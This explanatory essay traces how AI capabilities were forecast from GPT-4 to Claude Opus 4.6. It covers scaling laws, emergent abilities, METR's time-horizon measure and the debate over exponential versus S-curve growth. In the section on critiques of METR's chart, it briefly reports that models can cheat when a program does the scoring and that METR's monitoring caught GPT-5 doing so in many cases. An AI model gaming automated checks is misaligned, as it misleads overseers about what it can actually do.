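OpenAI knew roughly how well GPT-4 would predict text before it had trained the model. Its researchers trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted the formula

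L(C) = a · C^b + c

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and b is negative, so that the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is a floor, which Kaplan's formula for GPT-3 did not have. It stands for the part of the text that no model could predict.

The floor matters in a long extrapolation. Suppose the floor, c, is 1.0, and the part of the loss above it starts at 1.0 and shrinks by 30% with every tenfold increase in compute. The loss then runs 2.00, 1.70, 1.49, 1.34, 1.24. Someone who fitted a formula without a floor to the first two values would predict a final loss of 1.04, which is far too low.

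Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, the researchers predicted its final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training text. They based the prediction on a fit to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and they report that it was highly accurate. They extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of compute, compared with the two by which GPT-3 extended the trend when its results confirmed Kaplan's formula.

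They also tried to predict a skill. HumanEval consists of 164 short programming problems, and a solution counts only if it passes a set of automatic tests. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. The researchers found that the pass rates approximately followed

−average of log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants and the average runs over a group of problems. If the left-hand side is 3 for a small model and halves with every tenfold increase in compute, it goes from 3 to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to typical pass rates of 5%, 22%, 47% and 69%. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

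The formula works only if the small models sometimes solve each problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The researchers therefore set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. They based their predictions on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded the predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The prediction was very close for the third-easiest group, the one whose result they published. They reported that the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

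These are good forecasts, but OpenAI published them only after they had come true, and outsiders did not have the small models or the training method. No comparable forecasts existed for the bar exam or Caplan's midterm. On one task, extrapolation would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

The Hindsight Neglect task asks whether someone was right to accept a bet. For example, a man with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 accepts and happens to win. His decision was still bad, because the bet loses $89 on average. In the prompt's solved examples, good decisions always turn out well and bad ones badly, so a model may wrongly learn to judge a decision by its outcome. Up to GPT-3.5, larger models had done worse on the task than smaller ones. GPT-4 got almost every question right, though a forecaster who extended the trend would have expected it to do worse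 still.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Reversals are rare, but researchers had already collected many examples of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' results would therefore not predict it.

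One of their examples is MMLU. Language models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better. Another is a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design was unsuited to comparing sentences. Google's PaLM, which shares the relevant feature of that design but used about eight times as much compute, did better than chance, so it would have been a mistake to conclude from GPT-3's result that the design could not do the task.

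Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model gets each one right with probability p, and that an error in one step does not affect the others. If only a completely correct answer counts, the probability of success is

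p^n

For a task with 20 steps, this gives the following results.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of errors in 20 steps | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

A model whose accuracy per step rises from 0.50 to 0.80 makes less than half as many errors, but its score on the whole task is still almost zero. The next improvement, from 0.80 to 0.98, is smaller in percentage points but raises the score from 1% to 67%. Anyone who saw only the last column would think the ability had suddenly appeared.

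Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models of the GPT-3 family. When they required the whole answer to be right, larger models showed a sharp jump. When they instead counted the symbols that needed changing to correct the answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. They also found that small models had some ability. A model that solves one problem in 1,000 has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a test of 200 problems, so they needed a larger test to detect that ability.

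They then looked at BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks in which others had found emergent abilities. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under just two ways of scoring. One accepts only an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition models by choosing a strict enough measure.

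OpenAI's formula for programming fits this explanation well. If the loss on each step falls as a power of compute, then −log p = (C/C₀)^(−k). For a program with n steps, the logarithm turns the power into a multiplication:

−log(p^n) = n · (−log p) = n · (C/C₀)^(−k)

This has the same form as OpenAI's formula, with α equal to n · C₀^k. Taking the logarithm of the pass rate undoes the effect of all-or-nothing scoring, leaving a smooth curve that the researchers could extend. The match is only approximate because real programming errors are not independent.

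### What the scoring explanation leaves open

The last column of the table often matters most to someone who wants to use a model. A tax return with four mistakes in 20 entries is useless, but a model that gets the whole return right two times out of three can save work if someone checks the result. This change in usefulness is real even if nothing sudden happened inside the model. In principle, a forecaster can predict it with the formula p^n, but only if they have measured the accuracy per step (p) and know how many steps the task takes (n).

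The formula also cannot explain jumps in multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where the model gives a single letter. For this reason, Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that scoring without partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that scores based on the probabilities the model gives to the answers rise more smoothly, but such scores can't be used to tell when the right option will become more probable than the others.

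Schaeffer and a larger group explained part of the difficulty in a follow-up paper at a 2025 conference, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose that on a multiple-choice question, a model gives the right option a probability of 30% and the most tempting wrong option 40%. If a larger model gives them 36% and 34%, its answer is right. If it gives them 36% and 45%, its answer is still wrong, even though the right option gained just as much. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change. The group found that each step from the original probabilities to the final score weakened the relation between scale and performance.

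Some evidence also suggests that there are real thresholds. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) followed models of several sizes through training. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, which was about the same for models of different sizes, and then began to rise. This happened even with a smooth measure, so harsh scoring cannot explain it, though a still more sensitive measure might have detected earlier progress.

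Chance is another possible explanation for sudden jumps. In a 2025 study of small models, Rosie Zhao and colleagues repeated the same training many times with different random starting values. On some tasks, a run either learned the general rule or failed to, with few results in between. The share of runs that succeeded rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump, even though the odds of success had changed smoothly. Companies can rarely afford to repeat their largest training runs, so they normally see only one outcome for each leading model.

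Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) examined the assumption that steps are independent, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of numbers and told them exactly which ones to look up and add to a running total, so that no planning or outside knowledge was necessary. If accuracy per step stayed constant, a model would have an even chance of finishing a task with

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

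steps. This gives about 34 steps for p = 0.98, 69 for 0.99 and 693 for 0.999. Near perfect accuracy, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can finish. A gain of one percentage point on a short test can therefore be worth a great deal on a long one.

In the experiment, however, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models did this too, but models that reasoned at length before answering largely did not. The simple formula is therefore too optimistic for a model whose mistakes lead to more mistakes, and too pessimistic for one that notices and corrects them.

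*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. The smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues uncovered are easier to find after the fact, when researchers know which measure to choose. OpenAI's success with HumanEval shows that scores on some tasks can be predicted in advance, but it required many small models, a suitable measure and problems that the small models could sometimes solve.

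### Pass marks and release dates

Pass marks have much the same effect as all-or-nothing scoring. American states that use the Uniform Bar Exam require roughly 260 to 270 points. GPT-3.5 scored 213, too low to pass in any of them, and GPT-4 scored 298, enough to pass in all of them. If OpenAI had released ten models in between, each about eight points better than the last, the first six would also have failed everywhere, and the news that AI could pass the bar exam would still have come all at once. Caplan's bet has two pass marks, one for an A and one for the number of As, which is why the odds changed so much after a single result.

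The public also saw few of the steps between models. Most people had never used a language model before ChatGPT. OpenAI had offered improved versions of GPT-3 to software developers throughout 2022, so ChatGPT was a smaller advance for them. Someone who had last read about AI when GPT-3 came out in May 2020 saw almost three years of progress at once when GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI later estimated it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 65 times as much as GPT-3's. That is six doublings in 34 months, or one every 5.7 months, which matches the doubling time of five to six months that Epoch AI found for leading models. Some agreement is expected, because GPT-4 is one of the models used to calculate that trend. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, compute, the main input, grew at about its usual rate.

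Widely spaced releases can also make progress look faster than it is, because the interval between them is a poor guide to how long the improvement took. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out three and a half months apart, and the marks Caplan gave them rose by 42 points, or 12 points a month. At that rate, the next model would have had a perfect score before the end of May. But OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022 and GPT-4 that August, and it spent the months before GPT-4's release testing the model and making it safer. It did not release a model called GPT-5 until August 2025.

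## From GPT-4 to GPT-5, 2023 to 2025: talk of a plateau and a new way to measure progress

For more than a year after March 2023, no company released a model clearly much better than GPT-4, and some observers concluded that progress had stalled. Similar claims returned in late 2024 and again when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. By METR's estimates, the length of the software tasks that the best models could complete grew at least 25-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both sides had evidence, partly because they were looking at different tasks and partly because the growth was very uneven.

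### The quiet year after GPT-4

The best-known benchmarks left little room for higher scores. A year after GPT-4's release, the leading models scored about 90% on MMLU, roughly expert level, so even a much better model could gain only a few more points.

Everyday use hid progress for a similar reason. GPT-4 could already write a good polite email, so a stronger model couldn't improve it much. The difference showed in harder tasks that most users never tried, such as finding a bug in a large program.

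A deeper reason for doubt, argued in the 2023 essay *The AI Progress Paradox*, is that people discover the full difficulty of some problems only after solving parts of them. Engineers had to teach driverless cars to stay in their lane before they could discover the problems caused by emergency crews, wet concrete, or pranksters who put traffic cones on the bonnet. By 2023 such cars had driven millions of miles and still weren't ready for general use. Similarly, GPT-4's exam results suggested that the exams needed less reasoning than people had thought. The tasks that AI had mastered required no background knowledge of a particular workplace, and a qualified person could do each part in a few minutes without revising anything.

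This is a good reason to expect delays, but it gives no way to estimate them. It also makes the view hard to refute, because any new success can count as proof that the task was easier than it looked. The claim about longer work is more useful because researchers can test it, as METR did in 2025.

### Aschenbrenner counts factors of ten

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the quiet was misleading. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI had fired him that April, and he launched the essay alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He therefore stood to gain if investors believed him.

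He counted factors of ten. If a better algorithm achieved the same result with a tenth of the compute, he treated it as equivalent to ten times more compute. He multiplied the growth in hardware by the gain in efficiency to get what he called effective compute.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3,000 to 10,000 times | 100 times very likely, 1,000 times plausible |
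| Efficiency of algorithms | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 1,000 times, best guess 100 |
| Effective compute | About 30,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 1 million times, best guess 100,000 |

Aschenbrenner assumed that compute and efficiency would each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times, so effective compute would grow tenfold each year. At that rate, it would grow 10,000 times in four years, not 100,000. But GPT-4's release and the end of 2027 are almost five years apart, which accounts for most of the difference.

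The efficiency figure had some support. In image recognition, where research was mostly public, the compute needed to reach a given result fell at about this rate from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty.

Aschenbrenner added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as tools, step-by-step reasoning and training on human judgements. On one set of METR's tasks, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time, the released version 20%, and a version with later training and better software around it nearly 40%. He could not convert the gains from unhobbling into effective compute with any confidence, but he expected them to turn chatbots into something like a remote employee.

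Aschenbrenner himself acknowledged that progress could stall for lack of training data. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public crawl of the web contained perhaps 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Repeating the same text helps at first, but adds almost nothing after about 16 passes. He was still confident that the companies would find a way around the shortage, because insiders were optimistic and deep learning had overcome earlier obstacles.

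His step from compute to ability was weaker. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and inferred that another jump of the same size would produce an expert. These comparisons have no unit, so the same factor of compute may not bring the same gain in usefulness twice. GPT-4 could pass school exams, but it could not learn a job over several months, as a student who passes those exams can. Even by his own numbers, the next jump could be smaller than the last. The low end of his range was a factor of 1,000, or three factors of ten, compared with 4.5 to 6 between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

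One of his more specific ideas soon looked right. He noted that GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens coherently to work through a problem, and compared this to a few minutes of human thought. A model that could use millions would have the equivalent of months. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, might teach models to plan and correct their mistakes. He had only recently left OpenAI, so he may have been drawing partly on what he knew from working there.

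### Reasoning models and the limits of size

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out its working at length, often in thousands of tokens, before it answers. Developers train it on problems whose answers a computer can check, adjusting its parameters to make the kinds of working that led to right answers more likely. Google's Minerva also wrote out its reasoning in 2022, but it had learned to do so by imitating text.

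OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a math contest for strong American school students, while GPT-4o, the company's previous leading model, solved 12%. o1's accuracy improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to work on each problem. This gave developers two more ways to use compute, besides making models larger and training them on more text.

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had levelled off. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 36.7% on AIME, about four times GPT-4o's score but far below the 87.3% of o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model.

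The plateau view was largely right about one source of progress, larger models. A larger model still did better, but on mathematics and programming OpenAI gained more by spending the same money on reasoning. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so anyone who expected each new GPT to use a hundred times more compute than the last was wrong. The plateau view's mistake was to infer that progress as a whole had stopped. Forecasters of the MATH benchmark had made a similar mistake in 2021, when they extrapolated from the effect of model size. Google then improved the score by other means.

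Most people did not see the change. Shortly after the release of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that 7% of users on the standard paid plan and fewer than 1% of free users had been using reasoning models on a given day.

### METR's time horizon, step by step

To compare models as different as GPT-2 and o3, researchers needed a scale that new models would not reach the top of within a year or two. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a scale based on how long tasks take people. They first published their results in March 2025 and later added newer models such as o3, which OpenAI released that April.

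They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying the shell script among four files, take a person a few seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a program to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about 8 hours.

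Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, then did most of the tasks while being timed. The researchers collected over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. For most tasks, they defined the length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. Each model also attempted each task about eight times, using a computer on which it could run commands.

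The next step was to fit a curve for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The function σ is the S-curve from 0 to 1 that also describes benchmark scores. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for other success rates, and for 80% it is

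80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, β is about 0.86, and a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has these chances of success.

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |

As tasks get longer, a model's success rate falls more gradually than it would if the model had the same small chance of error at every step. With a constant chance of error, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The decline is probably more gradual because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so a model fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones.

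Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 had one of about 110 minutes, 3,300 times as long. The line gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. If the chosen tasks are too easy for models, all the horizons are overestimated by the same factor, which moves the line up without changing its slope. They were therefore more confident in the doubling time than in the horizon of any one model.

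### How well the measure stands up

The researchers repeated the analysis in several ways. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly the same rate as in the main analysis. Using only the longer tasks and the models since 2023 gave 172 days, within the margin of error. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of repairs to real software, the doubling time was only about 70 days. The researchers suspected this was too short, because the benchmark's annotators had underestimated how long the easy repairs take. Four repairs that were supposed to take less than 15 minutes took METR's own testers 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Such underestimates make weak models look weaker than they are, which exaggerates the later growth.

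The trend may not hold for ordinary work, which is less tidy than the tasks used to measure it. Kwa and colleagues scored those tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or irreversible mistakes. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after accounting for task length. But between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. The test covered a limited range of messiness, because the average task scored only 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

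Experience in a particular workplace also matters a great deal. On a few real problems in METR's own code, outside professionals took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes and an outsider about an hour and a half. Models failed at it in about 30 attempts. Horizons therefore better reflect the work of a capable newcomer than that of an established employee, which gives *The AI Progress Paradox* some support.

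The human times may be too short, because the researchers discarded failed attempts, and people who fail at a hard task might have needed much longer than those who succeeded. When METR calculates a time horizon for its human testers the same way as for models, it gets only about 1.5 hours, although it paid them to work for up to eight. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is too low, because the pay encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task.

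*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) finds the trend clear enough to suggest that METR is measuring something real, but notes that human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty for AI. Models struggle with some spatial puzzles that people solve at once, but quickly do other tasks that would take people a long time. In notes that METR (2026) published the following January, one of the paper's main authors complained that many readers overstated the precision of the horizons. He added that a two-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing work that would take a person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours. The model is usually much faster than a person.

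### GPT-5 and the forecast from GPT-4

GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected another leap like GPT-4. TLDR AI's *OpenAI GPT-5, Cursor CLI, Grok ads* (2025) summarised one early review, which found the model excellent for most daily users. But developers who already worked with several AI agents at once saw "a significant upgrade to an old paradigm rather than a leap forward".

The following time horizons, all measured on METR's original tasks, help explain the reaction. They come from Kwa and colleagues and from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which gives o3 a slightly shorter horizon than Kwa and colleagues do.

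| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 29 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 |

GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's, but only about 1.5 times as long as o3's. People who had followed each release saw a modest improvement in GPT-5, whereas much of the public had seen several years of progress at once in GPT-4.

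The table also supports the view that progress slowed in the first year. The horizon grew from GPT-4 to GPT-4o at a rate that would double it every 18 months, then doubled about every 100 days from GPT-4o to o3. The errors on each model are large, but they mostly shift all the estimates in the same direction, so the difference between the two rates is probably real.

How well would an exponential forecast have done? Suppose that someone in March 2023 had known METR's latest estimate of GPT-4's horizon, 3.5 minutes, and the doubling time of 207 days. GPT-5 came out 877 days later, which is 4.24 doublings:

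3.5 × 2^(877/207) ≈ 66 minutes

METR estimates GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, more than three times the forecast. A straight line from GPT-2 through GPT-4 would have been much further off, at about five and a half minutes. The forecaster would have needed a doubling time of 148 days to get 214 minutes from the exponential.

Part of the gap comes from a change in the tasks. The figure of 207 days comes from the original 170 tasks, while the figures of 3.5 and 214 minutes come from a revised set of 228 that METR introduced in January 2026. The revision lowered the estimate for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5. METR has since corrected a fitting error that had modestly inflated the horizons of recent models. On the original tasks, the same calculation starts from 5.4 minutes and predicts 102, compared with a measured 138. The prediction is still too low, but it is well within GPT-5's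 confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes.

The rest of the gap appeared before GPT-5. Extrapolating from o3's 94 minutes in April 2025 with a doubling time of 207 days gives 137 minutes for August, almost exactly the measured value. The forecast from GPT-4 was too low because growth sped up between May 2024 and April 2025, which a doubling time averaged over six years could not reflect.

Reasoning models explain only some of the acceleration. The second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, yet its horizon was three times GPT-4o's. Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers had begun to train models specifically to carry out long series of actions. They examined 31 failures by a GPT-4 model and 32 by o1. The GPT-4 model had kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failures, and o1 had done so in only 2. A model that notices its mistakes can finish much longer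 tasks even if it makes nearly as many. The researchers thought this kind of training might keep growth fast, but might also be a one-time gain.

The time-horizon scale may have exaggerated the speed of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. One possible reason is that people spend much of their time on short tasks reading. In recordings of tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, and the horizons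 of the late-2024 models were at the top. But horizons kept growing quickly beyond 30 minutes, so the flat difficulty in this range cannot fully explain the fast growth.

The chart also relied on few tasks in the range where the leading models of 2025 advanced. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the chart, points out that only 14 tasks had an estimated length of one to four hours. A developer whose training data happened to resemble a few of those tasks could improve its model's result considerably without a similar improvement on other tasks. Models can also cheat when a program does the scoring, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions that its monitoring caught GPT-5 cheating in many cases.

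Better data would not have settled which doubling time to use. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast for the end of 2026 that came to seem too low, even though it extended the long-run trend and added a little in case growth had sped up.

### Schrittwieser's comparison with Covid-19

In September 2025, seven weeks after the release of GPT-5, Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked on DeepMind's Go-playing programs, published a short essay called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. Talk of a bubble and a plateau reminded him of the first weeks of Covid-19, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility although anyone could extrapolate the case numbers. He thought people were making the same mistake with AI. They noticed that it still made errors, or that two successive models seemed similar in conversation,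 and concluded that it would never do its work well.

His main evidence was METR's chart. To show that the trend was not limited to software, he added GDPval, an OpenAI test of work from 44 occupations. Experts compared models' work with professionals' without knowing which was which, and rated the best model's work as good or better in nearly half the cases. He predicted from these trends that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts in many industries before the end of that year.

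The first prediction did not require growth to speed up. At 207 days per doubling, GPT-5's 138-minute horizon would take 1.8 doublings to reach eight hours, in August 2026. But that horizon is for tasks the model fails half the time, and few employers would call that a day's independent work. GPT-5's 80% horizon was only about 25 minutes and, at METR's long-run rate, would reach eight hours around the end of 2027.

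Some readers replied that epidemics are a standard example of exponential growth that ends. Others doubted that language models could lead to general intelligence, since they handle things like three-dimensional space badly. The comparison with Covid-19 has another weakness. Epidemiologists knew that cases were doubling because each infected person infected several others, and they could say what would stop the growth. The doubling of time horizons has no such explanation. It depends on how much companies invest and what researchers discover, both of which can change from one year to the next.

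Still, the fact that epidemics end does not excuse those who ignored COVID-19 in February 2020. Case numbers levelled off in each wave only after millions of infections. A critic who wants to show that AI's growth will stop before it matters much needs evidence of where the ceiling is, and there was none in METR's data. Kwa and colleagues wrote that, with no sign of the horizon levelling off, it was "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

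## 2026: whether the growth is exponential or the middle of an S-curve

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's measurements of time horizons did not support exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve whose inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. Within two weeks, METR had measured a model with a time horizon far above the curve's ceiling. That result refuted their curve but did not prove that growth is exponential, and by November some researchers thought growth had become faster than exponential.

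### The case for an S-curve

Ge and colleagues used 15 models that had each been among the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. They took each model's 50% time horizon, h, and its release date, d, and looked for the constants that best fitted the curve

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here σ is the S-curve from 0 to 1, so γ is the ceiling.

The data gave some reason to suspect that growth was slowing. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with o3 and GPT-5 in between. The doubling times for the three steps were roughly 70, 200 and 320 days. Doubling times lengthen on an S-curve because its relative growth rate falls from the beginning and has halved by the inflection point.

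Their second model offers an explanation. It splits a language model's ability into base ability, which comes mostly from size and training data, and reasoning ability, and it multiplies the two:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The second factor, reasoning, is 1 for models that do not reason. If base ability is worth 20 minutes and reasoning multiplies it by five, the horizon is 100 minutes. Ge and colleagues let each ability follow its own S-curve. The inflection point for base ability is then 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and the one for reasoning is 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning arrived just in time to keep the horizon growing, and the horizon will level off unless another breakthrough of similar size follows.

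Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about products of S-curves. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so if three similar factors level off one after another, the product's growth rate falls from three units to two, then one, then zero. The theorem assumes that all the factors exist from the start, in which case growth can only slow down. METR's trend sped up after 2024, which in this framework requires a new factor. Ge and colleagues leave the question of whether to expect more new factors to people who know the technology.

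### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Ge and colleagues compared the models by their mean squared error. Taking the square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Model | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 5 |
| Base × reasoning, both S-curves | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 18 |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves | 23 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 54 |

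The single S-curve looks far better than METR's exponential when error is measured in minutes, but its constants were chosen to make that error small. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. In minutes, the early models hardly count. An estimate for GPT-2 that is 100 times too high is off by about three minutes, while an estimate for GPT-5 that is 10% too high is off by 14 minutes. The S-curve therefore fits the last few models well but can be badly wrong about the first five years.

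The bottom row confirms that the table's comparison is unfair. If reasoning contributes almost nothing, the product of two exponentials reduces to a single exponential like METR's. A more general formula cannot fit worse than its special case when both are fitted to the same target, yet here the product's typical error is three times as large.

Ge and colleagues also measured all these errors in-sample, on the same models they had used to fit each curve. They acknowledge both problems. A better test is to check each curve's predictions against later models.

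### The implied ceiling

The paper does not state the ceiling of its single S-curve, but it can be estimated, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On the tasks the paper used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

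METR had already published a higher result in December 2025, when it measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same tasks, but this model is not among the 15. The omission matters less because the confidence interval for that result, 110 to 1,268 minutes, included the ceiling.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. METR now estimates its time horizon at 719 minutes, 3.6 times the ceiling, using a revised set of tasks. The revision raised some models' horizons by up to 55%, but raising the ceiling by 55% would bring it to only 310 minutes.

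The second model's forecast was closer, but still too low. Until early July 2026 it stays close to METR's long-run exponential, which gives about seven and a half hours for July when extended from GPT-5's 138 minutes. Opus 4.6 had already reached twelve hours by February. An exponential with METR's slow doubling time was too low by just as much, so this result doesn't show whether the growth is exponential or an S-curve.

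Samuel Hammond judged the paper more harshly in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). He called it an amusing example of "exponential blindness" because OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day it came out, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". The releases alone could not debunk it, but METR's measurement of Opus 4.6, which followed on 20 February, could.

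Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares the paper to official energy forecasts that predicted every year that the growth of solar power would level off, while it kept growing. The essay says that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but not necessarily at the moment someone analyses it.

Ge and colleagues had written that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. This is a fair defence of the second model, but a weaker defence of the claim that the inflection point had already passed, because that claim was about the present and the next AI model's results contradicted it.

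### Four forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6

An exponential forecast needs a doubling time, and METR (2026) offered several when it revised its tasks in January.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row barely changes, partly because METR reused the old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The other doubling times shortened because the revision widened the gap between early and recent models. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

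GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on the revised tasks, and Opus 4.6 came out 182 days later. With a doubling time of 131 days, the forecast for Opus 4.6 is

214 × 2^(182/131) ≈ 560 minutes

The same calculation with the other doubling times, and a straight line for comparison, gives the following.

| Method | Forecast for 5 February 2026 (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Straight line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 | 385 |
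| Doubling every 196.5 days | 407 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 560 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 883 |
| METR's measurement | 719 |

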